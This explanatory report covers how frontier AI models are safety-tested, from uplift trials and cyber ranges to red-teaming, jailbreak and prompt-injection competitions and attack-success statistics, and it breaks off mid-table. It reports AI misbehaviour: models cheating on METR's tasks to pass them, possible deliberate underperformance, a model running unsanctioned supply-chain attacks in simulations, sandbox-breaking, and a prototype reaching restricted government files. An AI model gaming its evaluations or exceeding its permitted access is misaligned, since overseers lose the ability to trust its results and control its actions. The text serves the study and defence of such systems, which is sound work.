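# Safety Tests for Frontier AI Models: Red-Teaming, Evaluations and Interpretability in Developer Practice and Regulation

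## What are frontier safety tests, and who relies on them?

Frontier safety tests are technical procedures that produce evidence about the dangers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. They examine what a model could help a person do, how well its safeguards hold up, and how it behaves without exact instructions. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run most of the tests. Independent organisations and government institutes run others, usually with less access. Lawmakers have started to make parts of the practice legally required.

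Testing is so important because a model's abilities, including some that nobody intended, emerge as developers train it on large amounts of data, rather than being programmed line by line. Developers find out what a model can do by testing it, but Barnett and Thiergart (2024) add in *Declare and Justify* that even testing sometimes does not settle the question.

### What counts as a frontier model

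A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The same model might write software, answer medical questions and plan a laboratory experiment. The threshold rises as models improve, so any definition needs a standard of comparison. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of general benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. An older and looser definition in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) also requires the model to differ from existing ones in scale, design or mix of abilities, because researchers understand novel models less well.

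Legislators have mostly defined frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, which is easier to measure than capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two best-known thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define the frontier by capability because it is more closely tied to risk. But a developer can calculate training compute before anyone tests the model, which is useful for a rule that has to specify who must do the testing.

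### Four tests of one danger

Suppose a company has trained a new model and worries that someone could use it to make a dangerous pathogen. The company has several separate questions to answer, and a reassuring answer to one is little evidence about the others.

A **dangerous-capability evaluation** tests whether a model can help at all with a harmful task. The testers want to find the model's upper limit, so they put work into elicitation, using better prompts, extra tools, repeated attempts and sometimes further training. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, places these tests after the model has learned to follow instructions but before the developer has added safety guardrails. In one design, the uplift study, researchers give one group of people the model and another group only web search,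 then ask both to complete particular steps of a protocol for synthesising a pathogen. The difference between the groups' results is an estimate of how much danger the model adds to what was already available.

In a **safeguard test**, testers switch on a model's protections and try to get harmful help from it anyway. They might target the model's trained refusals, a classifier that screens questions and answers, or the restrictions on who gets an account. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that reliably gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw that came to light only after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions a crowd-sourced effort that produced over 60,000 successful exploits against 19 production models. This kind of adversarial searching is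 called red-teaming, and testers also use this method to look for raw capability or bad behaviour.

The meaning of a test result depends on which version of the model the testers had. If they request a pathogen protocol with the safeguards on and the model refuses, they learn something about the safeguards but almost nothing about whether the model can produce the protocol. If it can, a user who later gets around the refusal will get the protocol.

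A **propensity test** puts a model in a situation where it could take a harmful action that nobody has requested, then records how often it does so. For example, a scientist might ask a model with access to laboratory software to work on a vaccine. The test would check whether the model, on its own initiative, designs a more transmissible strain because that would make the vaccine data look better. The field's vocabulary is not entirely settled. Shevlane and colleagues called such tests "alignment evaluations" and wanted them to check whether models pursue goals nobody gave them, seek power or resist being shut down. They also included resistance to malicious users under this heading, though testing for that is closer to a safeguard test in the sense used here.

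A model's propensity to cause a particular harm matters only if the model is capable of causing it. If a model can design a pathogen, for example, preventing that harm depends entirely on its propensities and safeguards. Shevlane and colleagues therefore proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves. A developer would then need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence about the model's behaviour to deploy it.

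An **interpretability analysis** tries to interpret a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question. Testers could collect activations from questions about hazardous virology and from harmless questions, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. They might then ask for the protocol again. If the model replies that it lacks the information, but its activations resemble those it produces on hazardous questions it has answered correctly, the testers have grounds to suspect that the reply understates the model's knowledge. They could follow up by steering, which means pushing the activations in a chosen direction and checking whether the answer changes.

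That would only be a reason to investigate further. A probe can detect the topic of a question without detecting whether the model could answer it correctly, and no pattern of activations proves that the resulting protocol would work in a laboratory. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with expert advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe monitoring internal computations as a potentially efficient way to detect deception, but judge that current methods lack robustness and reliability.

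The pathogen example is realistic. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests had not shown that the models could give such help, so the safeguards were a precaution. The 2025 Singapore Consensus states more generally that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

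### How much of the model a tester can see

The access a developer grants determines which of these tests a person can run. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted three software-testing terms that the field now uses widely.

| Access | What the tester gets | What that allows in the pathogen case |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Ask for the protocol in many ways; run an uplift study |
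| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or a selection of activations | See how close the model came to a hazardous answer that it did not give |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients (signals that show how a change to the model would change its output), with the ability to alter the model | Train probes, steer the model, or retrain it to remove its refusals |

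In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count two things as black-box access that ordinary customers may not get: a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and the text in which a model reasons before it answers. A tester with both can learn far more than an ordinary customer, but still has only text to work from.

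The line between grey-box and white-box access is less clear. Casper and colleagues say fine-tuning, or further training, needs white-box access or close to it. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box, and reserve "white-box" for testers who can also change the training objective. Casper and colleagues also describe an intermediate arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, in which the tester can run any analysis through an interface but cannot copy the weights. They use "outside-the-box" access to mean access to materials such as training data, documentation and the developer's internal test results, which testers cannot get by examining the model itself.

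A statement that outside experts tested a model and found no serious problem is hard to interpret without knowing what they had access to. If they had only black-box access, they did not examine the model's internals.

### Who uses the results

Developers are the first to rely on these tests. A company with a new model has to decide whether to continue training it, whether to release it, which safeguards to release it with, and how strongly to protect its weights from theft. Shevlane and colleagues argued that evaluations should inform all of these decisions, and that a sufficiently worrying result should delay a planned training run or pause one already under way. But the company interpreting the results also has a financial stake in them. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule.

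Outside evaluators, such as the research organisations METR and Apollo Research, judge whether the evidence supports a developer's claim about a model and how much confidence they can express in public, given what the developer let them see. They do not decide whether the model is released. Their independence is valuable only if they are willing to say when they can't tell whether the evidence supports the claim.

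Regulators have to decide whether a company has met its obligations, whether to demand more evidence, and whether to restrict or penalise it, usually before the science is settled. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Regulators who make rules too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting too long leaves the public exposed. Much of the evidence that would help them comes from the companies they regulate.

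### From a research proposal to legal duties

In May 2023 Shevlane and colleagues, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed that developers test models for risks that could cause tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Existing evaluations dealt mostly with matters such as bias, toxicity and truthfulness. Their proposal added a distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to do, and outlined a system in which internal teams, external researchers and independent auditors would all test models before release. They conceded that the supply of auditors was underdeveloped.

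Companies then wrote the idea into their own policies. In 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers use such documents to name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

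Governments built testing capacity over the same period. The summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 put frontier risks on the diplomatic agenda, and Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Barnett and Thiergart wrote that year that governments were "requiring" developers to provide access, which seems too strong a word for voluntary agreements. According to Brundage and colleagues, the two institutes' tests revealed safety issues that developers fixed before release.

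Binding duties came last. The EU AI Act entered into force in 2024, and a 2025 Code of Practice spelled out its requirements for developers of the most advanced models, including evaluations and incident reports. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. *United States*, lawyer Tam's November 2026 survey of the rules, describes the federal approach, by contrast, as largely voluntary and led by industry.

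In June 2026, a prototype OpenAI model got into restricted files on an Australian government health website. The company did not alert the government until September, when it sent a message to a generic inbox that staff checked once a day. In November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory safeguards and a new regulator, as The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports.

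### When a regulator can act on a test

A voluntary test and an enforceable one may be technically identical, even with the same questions about the same pathogen. They differ in who chose the test, who can see the evidence, and what must happen if the result is bad.

In voluntary testing, the developer picks the tests, the version of the model and the date, and negotiates terms with any outsiders who take part. Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. Legislation does not necessarily change this. California's law requires companies to have a safety framework but leaves the content of the tests largely to them. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own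 risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. Australia's plan would go further and oblige companies to allow independent evaluation, although Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government has published no draft law, thresholds or starting date.

Developers decide how much evidence from voluntary tests to publish, usually in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model and reports the tests on it. A regulator with legal powers can ask for the rest, but that power is of little use if the regulator cannot tell whether the documents it receives are accurate. In November 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.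 It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also covers an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complain that the most demanding European obligations still rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check evaluation results for itself.

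The consequences of a bad test result vary by regime. Under a voluntary framework, the developer is expected to do what its framework promises, and it judges for itself whether it has. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found AI companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. In Europe, according to the open letter, measures range from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. New York's penalties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million and can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They enforce duties such as publishing a safety framework and reporting critical incidents within 72 hours. On that account, a company would not break any rule merely by discovering that its model gives excellent advice on pathogens.

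Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulation halt development when evaluations show unacceptable danger, and also when a developer cannot justify the assumptions behind a finding of no such danger, for instance that its testers drew out everything the model can do. Under this rule, a company could not clear its model merely by failing to find anything. They think that many of these assumptions cannot currently be well justified, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly today might have to stop a great deal of work.

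## How does a dangerous-capability evaluation reach a verdict?

A dangerous-capability evaluation addresses a question that nobody can test directly, such as whether a model would help someone start an epidemic. Testers substitute a question they can measure safely, then use the results to judge whether the model is above or below a threshold. Choosing the substitute takes a series of decisions, which introduce the assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart want developers to justify.

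### From a threat to a threshold

Testers start with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, how they would do it, and what the AI would contribute. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. Its CB-1 threshold is about people with basic technical backgrounds who want to make a known weapon. CB-2 is about whether a model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed them up. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, so the verdict on this model depends on which threat model the testers use.

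Testers next try to identify the bottleneck, the missing ability that currently stops that person. A beginner in biology might not know which steps to take, or might know them but lack the manual skill to carry them out. A model that answers every exam question correctly is alarming if the bottleneck is knowledge, but much less so if it is manual skill. Testers usually have to guess which ability is missing, and a wrong guess undermines every later step of the evaluation.

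Then they build proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes that require the same ability. Testers can't ask volunteers to make a pandemic virus or let a model attack a real company, so they use a harmless virus or a simulated network. A proxy always leaves something out, such as obtaining the materials or avoiding the police, and the more it leaves out, the more a success on it overstates the danger.

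Elicitation determines how much of the model's ability shows up on those tasks. Testers also choose which version of the model to test. For METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, and the raw text of the model's reasoning. Anthropic releases a single underlying model as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards on Fable. On one set of scientific tasks in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and the company attributes such gaps to Fable's safeguards. On a test of hazardous biology, the safeguards could easily determine most of the score.

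Testers also decide how long the model may work. Britain's AI Security Institute, or AISI, allowed models up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt in one series of hacking tasks and up to 50 million in another. The Decoder reports that success on AISI's harder tests kept rising with the budget, with no plateau even for the best models. A tester who stops early therefore gets a lower score, and the right budget is hard to determine because a rich attacker can always spend more. AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps running a test where the results are still uncertain and stops where they have settled. This saves money but doesn't determine how large a budget each attempt should have. A larger budget also may not help if the model is underperforming on purpose.

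A score also needs a baseline, which might be people without AI, human experts, or an older model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes two uplift trials, and *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the card, gives figures for the virology trial. Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those using Opus 4.5. The newest model therefore helped most, but a comparison between models cannot show how much any of them helps compared with having no AI. Somewhat oddly, Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor, perhaps because averages of this kind are noisy.

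Scoring can change the outcome as well. Testers have to decide whether partial progress counts, how many attempts the model gets, and what to do if it passes by breaking the rules.

Finally, they compare the result with a threshold, the level of ability at which a developer has promised to act. Many thresholds are described in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's upper tier for cyber risk applies to a model that can "conduct cyber operations completely and autonomously", invent new attacks and adapt to stay inside a network. No benchmark score translates directly into that description, so somebody has to judge whether a model meets it. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 falls short. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards on his blog thezvi, tends to accept such verdicts but asks what result would have led the company to a different one.

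### Biology: 153 novices and some expert teams

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people in a laboratory, whereas most biology evaluations test models with questions. Its threat model was a beginner who works alone and wants to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had minimal laboratory experience and worked through 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

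The participants had five tasks: using a pipette accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus that biologists use to deliver genes, and measuring RNA. They received goals but no protocols and had to pick their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

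The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus). In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group.

The numbers were so small that one more success in the AI group would have brought the two rates almost level, so this result does not prove that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the work turned out to be far harder than they expected. They calculate that, at the observed success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

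To get more information from the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could lower the success rate or more than double it. The estimated probability that the effect is positive is 85.5%. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people finished, which makes it weaker evidence than a test they had committed to in advance. They conclude that the benefit was modest. Someone who would act only if AI at least doubled the success rate could not decide from this result, because the interval includes values above and below two.

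A regulator that adopted that rule would still have to decide what to do about a doubling that the trial can neither confirm nor rule out.

Other ways of scoring the same eight weeks favour the AI group a little more. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group had completed 21 of the 22 steps. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, with a P value of 0.059, just above the usual cut-off for statistical significance. Those rates count the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. Without them, the rates are 79.7% and 62.5%, and the P value falls to 0.025. Counting them as failures is safer, because people may drop out for reasons connected with the tools they were given.

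The researchers also lowered the pass mark for producing virus to a fifth of the original, because the materials they had supplied limited what anyone could make. They made the change after the laboratory work had ended but before they knew who had been in which group, so they could not have biased the result on purpose. The success rate still depends partly on where they set the pass mark.

CB-2 concerns misuse by experts, so tests with beginners reveal little about it. For that threshold, Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Mythos 5.2 describes exercises in which expert teams had 16 hours and the model's help. One scenario involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another involved rare earths. According to passages quoted by Mowshowitz, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4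 for Opus 5.5. Most participants (13 of 16 in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the other) said they could not have finished in the time without the model.

Fifteen eight-hour days is 7.5 times as long as 16 hours, but that ratio isn't directly comparable to the factor of 1.4. Hong and colleagues compared two groups of people, while the 15 days are the graders' guess at what would have happened otherwise. People aren't very good at such guesses. In the novice trial, the internet group became more convinced over time that AI would have helped them, while the group that had AI became less convinced that it did.

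The teams' plans also scored poorly for feasibility, with no report so far above 3 out of 10. The card describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing literature that was only superficially relevant and overrating the novelty of small variations. A model can therefore help a team write a plan much faster without making the plan workable. Anthropic concluded that CB-2 was not met. Mowshowitz agrees, but doubts that this method would detect when a model does meet the threshold.

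### Cyber: a simulated company network

AISI's hacking tests used to consist mainly of capture-the-flag tasks, in which the hacker exploits a weakness to find hidden text. Before April 2025 no model could complete the expert-level tasks, and Mythos Preview now completes them 73% of the time. But each task covers only one skill, and a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. The institute decided that chaining was the bottleneck and built a cyber range, a simulated network for a model to attack from start to finish.

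The range is called "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps, spread over 4 subnets (separate sections of a network) and about 20 machines, and the model starts at the point where an attacker has just got in. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. These are the published rates of full completion:

| Model | Full completions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, earlier result | 2 of 10 | The Decoder |
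| GPT-5.5, later result | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | The Decoder |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | AISI |

With only ten attempts each, the jump from three successes to six could be luck. At the usual 95% level, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%. A real improvement is more likely because the newer version also solved a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, when no model had solved it before. AISI concludes that a later version of the same model can change the estimate without any new release. A verdict on an early version may therefore be out of date by launch day.

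Full completion is a demanding way to score. The Decoder reports that the leading models averaged around 22 of the 32 steps with a budget of 100 million tokens, even though most of their attempts failed to reach the end. How much harm a partial attack could do depends on where the valuable data is. If a company's customer records are at step 15, a model that stops at step 22 has already reached them.

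The range also makes attacks easier because it has no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alert. The results support the claim that some models can sometimes take over a small, undefended network. AISI does not claim that they would succeed against a well-defended one.

Scores from different companies are even harder to compare. On CyScenarioBench, another test of cyber skills, Anthropic lists 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but each laboratory's score comes from a different set of tasks, according to a footnote. Comparing Mythos 5.2 with Anthropic's own Mythos 5.1, which scored 61.7%, is more informative. In September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. That finding is about what a model tends to do rather than how capable it is.

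### Autonomy: the length of task a model can finish

METR looks at whether models could automate AI research, or copy themselves and operate outside human control. Both would require long stretches of independent work, so METR measures a "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a person would need for the task, not how long the model runs.

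The suite has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR runs the model on them and fits an S-shaped curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half.

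The curve works well if the model passes most short tasks and fails most long ones, because the 50% point then falls among tasks that METR ran. For very capable models, that point lies beyond the longest of those tasks. If β is 0.6, a model that succeeds on 80% of eight-hour tasks has an estimated horizon of about 40 hours, while one that succeeds on 90% has an estimated horizon of about 101 hours. A handful of results on the longest tasks can therefore more than double the estimate.

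An evaluation from the easier period shows how METR got from a horizon to a verdict. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It had already concluded that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to pose either of the two risks it was assessing. The new model was on trend, and METR knew of no important change in how OpenAI had built it or what it could access, so METR called it a low-risk increment. Even the top of the range was low enough that the uncertainty didn't affect the verdict.

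With GPT-5.6 Sol it made all the difference. METR detected a higher rate of cheating, meaning passes obtained by breaking the rules or exploiting loopholes, than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. R&D World gives the three results:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
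| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

Sol performs about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.6 under the first rule, but under the last it can do jobs that would take a person nearly seven working weeks. Discarding the cheating attempts removes data from some of the longest and most informative tasks. Few failures then remain to constrain the curve, so it can cross 50% almost anywhere, and the top of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

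The two scoring rules also measure slightly different things. Counting cheats as failures measures what the model achieves without cheating, but a model that cheated might well have been able to do the task honestly. Counting them as successes treats finding a loophole in the scoring as the same skill as writing the software. Neither quite measures what a runaway model could do, since such a model would not follow the task's rules and would not have METR's loopholes to exploit in the real world.

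Another approach is to estimate directly how much AI speeds up AI research. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns a doubling of its rate of progress, and the company stated in November 2026 that its internal use of Mythos 5.2 had not caused such a doubling. Mowshowitz objects that METR had just estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of 100 repeated fits came out at 2 or above. METR's best estimate was therefore below a doubling, but the data could not rule one out. The estimate was for a different internal model, which Mowshowitz considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in ability.

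He is right that the verdict depends on who bears the burden of proof. Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold by the best estimate, but it had if a model counts as having crossed until the evidence rules this out. The day after the release, Anthropic said in a filing for its share offering that the threshold had been met after all, because the wording covers acceleration the company expects as well as acceleration it has observed.

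### Why a proxy can mislead in both directions

A proxy test can make a model look more dangerous than it is. The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory questions written by experts, may be an example. Mythos Preview scored 0.574 against an expert baseline of 0.221 (*Section 2*), which suggests that the model is well beyond most virologists. But Hong and colleagues point out that such tests pose questions in specialists' technical language. A beginner may not know what to ask, and may miss a wrong answer that a specialist could spot.

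In the DNA assembly task, models frequently gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the transcripts and found frequent incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. They concluded that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. The trial's result may therefore not last, because developers can correct a model's advice more easily than they can improve its users' manual skill. The models in the trial are now well over a year old.

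Testers can also overestimate danger when they score separately two abilities that an attacker would need together. According to *Section 2*, Mythos Preview could design DNA sequences that assemble properly, or sequences that get past DNA suppliers' screening, but could not reliably do both at once. It would therefore have passed a separate test of each ability.

Memory may also inflate scores. In Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test, models try to find 1,829 software vulnerabilities that are already public. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Unless the testers control for it, a model could do well partly because it read about the flaws during training. Finding new vulnerabilities is better evidence of skill, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, says that Mythos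 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results at that task.

Proxies can also understate danger. In the novice trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model, and everyone had only four hours of training in using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Anthropic's expert teams had trouble with the software around the model, which a later product could fix without changing the model.

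The same test can overstate risk in some ways and understate it in others. The trial simplified the DNA work, which made success easier than in real life, but barred participants from asking anyone for help, which made it harder. AISI's range has no defenders, but it also has no human attacker to help the model when it gets stuck. A tester can't simply adjust the score by a safety margin, because it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it.

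### When a model passes every task

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. If a model passes all 30 tasks in a set, its true success rate on tasks of that kind is probably above 90%, but the tester can't tell from this set how far above, or whether next month's model is better.

This is awkward because many of these tests work best for ruling danger out. If a model cannot do the easy version of a dangerous task, it probably cannot do the real one. Once it can do the easy version, the test no longer rules danger out, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous either, because proxies overstate risk.

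Frontier models now commonly saturate evaluations. Reviewing an earlier model in *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi complained that Anthropic's autonomy evaluations were fully saturated and that the company was "going on vibes". By the time of Mythos 5.2, he considered ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, essentially saturated too. A benchmark can also be closer to saturation than a low score suggests. Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of the 869 tasks in ExploitGym, but some of those tasks are impossible, so the highest achievable score is below 869.

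Testers can respond by writing harder tasks, although these are expensive and may not stay useful for long. Mowshowitz quotes METR's assessment of an early version of Mythos 5.2, which includes Anthropic's report that the model solved a clear majority of research tasks representing about a month of unpublished academic work. The model also scored close to the maximum on a long task on which earlier models had scored between half and three quarters. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research at Anthropic, but said it was uncertain.

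## How does red-teaming find failures that fixed tests miss?

Testers can address saturation by writing harder questions, but a fixed set of questions does not change with the model's replies. A red-teamer reads each reply and uses it to choose the next attempt. If the model refuses one wording of a request but half-answers another, the red-teamer follows up on the half answer, whereas a fixed test continues with the next question.

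OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes both red-teaming and a fixed test for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it has learned to refuse. The fixed test uses prompts about biology, violence and hacking that OpenAI's attacker models wrote to get past older GPT models. The older models do badly on it, which OpenAI says is expected. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the prompts in those tests were also written to get past older models, that explains some of the gap, and an attacker who targeted Astra's own weaknesses might well lower its refusal rate.

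Half the fixed prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra could not do well on those just by learning one attacker's habits. The adaptive test uses attackers that respond to Astra's answers over several turns and differ considerably from those used in training. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. Both tests exclude the classifiers that protect the released product.

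### Experts, crowds and machines

Domain experts are slow and expensive, but they can tell a working protocol from plausible nonsense. When AISI tested OpenAI's biology safeguards, it used experts in both attacking AI systems and biosecurity. They looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work across many harmful requests. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models, its internal policy on biological misuse and the reasoning of the AI monitors that screen conversations. It also switched off some protections during the tests, which let the testers look for weaknesses in inner layers that a strong outer layer could have kept them from reaching.

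Public competitions bring in far more people. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena ran for three weeks with a $40,000 prize pool. In an indirect prompt injection, according to NIST, the American standards agency, someone puts malicious instructions into data that an AI agent may read, such as an email or a website. Dziemian (2026), writing for Gray Swan, the security company that ran the event, reports 464 participants and over 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models. At least one attack succeeded against each model. However, participants have little reason to look for failures that the prize rules don't reward.

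A weakness found in one company's model can help testers find weaknesses in another's. In another set of results from Gray Swan's platform, Zou found that between 15% and 50% of attacks also worked on other models (*Current State of AI Agent Security*). He argues that fixed benchmarks create a false sense of security, though Gray Swan has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells the alternative.

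Automated attackers are AI models that write attacks, observe the results and try again. They cost little per attempt and can run whenever a developer has a new version. OpenAI uses its automated attacker, GPT-Red, for both training and testing. Astra safely handled 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23%, which cut failures by a factor of about eighteen. OpenAI also ran an evaluation with Gray Swan, which is useful because a model trained against one attacker may be much weaker against others.

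Once a red team has found an attack, the developer can add it to a fixed set and rerun it on every new model, as OpenAI does with old jailbreaks. This is a good use of fixed tests because resistance can get worse between versions. OpenAI's November 2026 card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in passages quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, reports "regressions in jailbreak resistance". The company then adjusted what both models refuse, and Mowshowitz considers the problem partly mitigated.

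### One weakness, several success rates

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. An attacker usually needs only one success, so the rate for a single attempt can be very misleading. If every attempt independently has probability *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. At Astra's 0.21% failure rate on prompt injections, that chance would be about 19% in 100 tries and 88% in 1,000. This is why OpenAI reports its adaptive jailbreak test by attempt budget. With a budget of *n* attacks, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

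Zou reports one policy violation for every 25 chats and a 100% success rate across 50 agents. The first figure is a rate per chat and the second is the share of agents that somebody eventually broke, so the same competition could be reported as a success rate of 4% or 100%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 with prompt injections on a graphical interface, and VentureBeat reports the results from the model's February 2026 system card. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, about eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%. Some test scenarios were probably easy to break while others resisted nearly everything, so most of the later attempts added little. An attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often than independent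 attempts would. Developers therefore have to measure how the success rate grows with the number of attempts, because they can't calculate it from the rate for one attempt.

With safeguards on, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment it was zero, even without safeguards. Opus 4.6 therefore has no single attack success rate, and the same goes for other models. These published figures all describe prompt injection, but the attackers, budgets and conditions differ:

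| Rate | System | Attempts | Conditions | Reported by |
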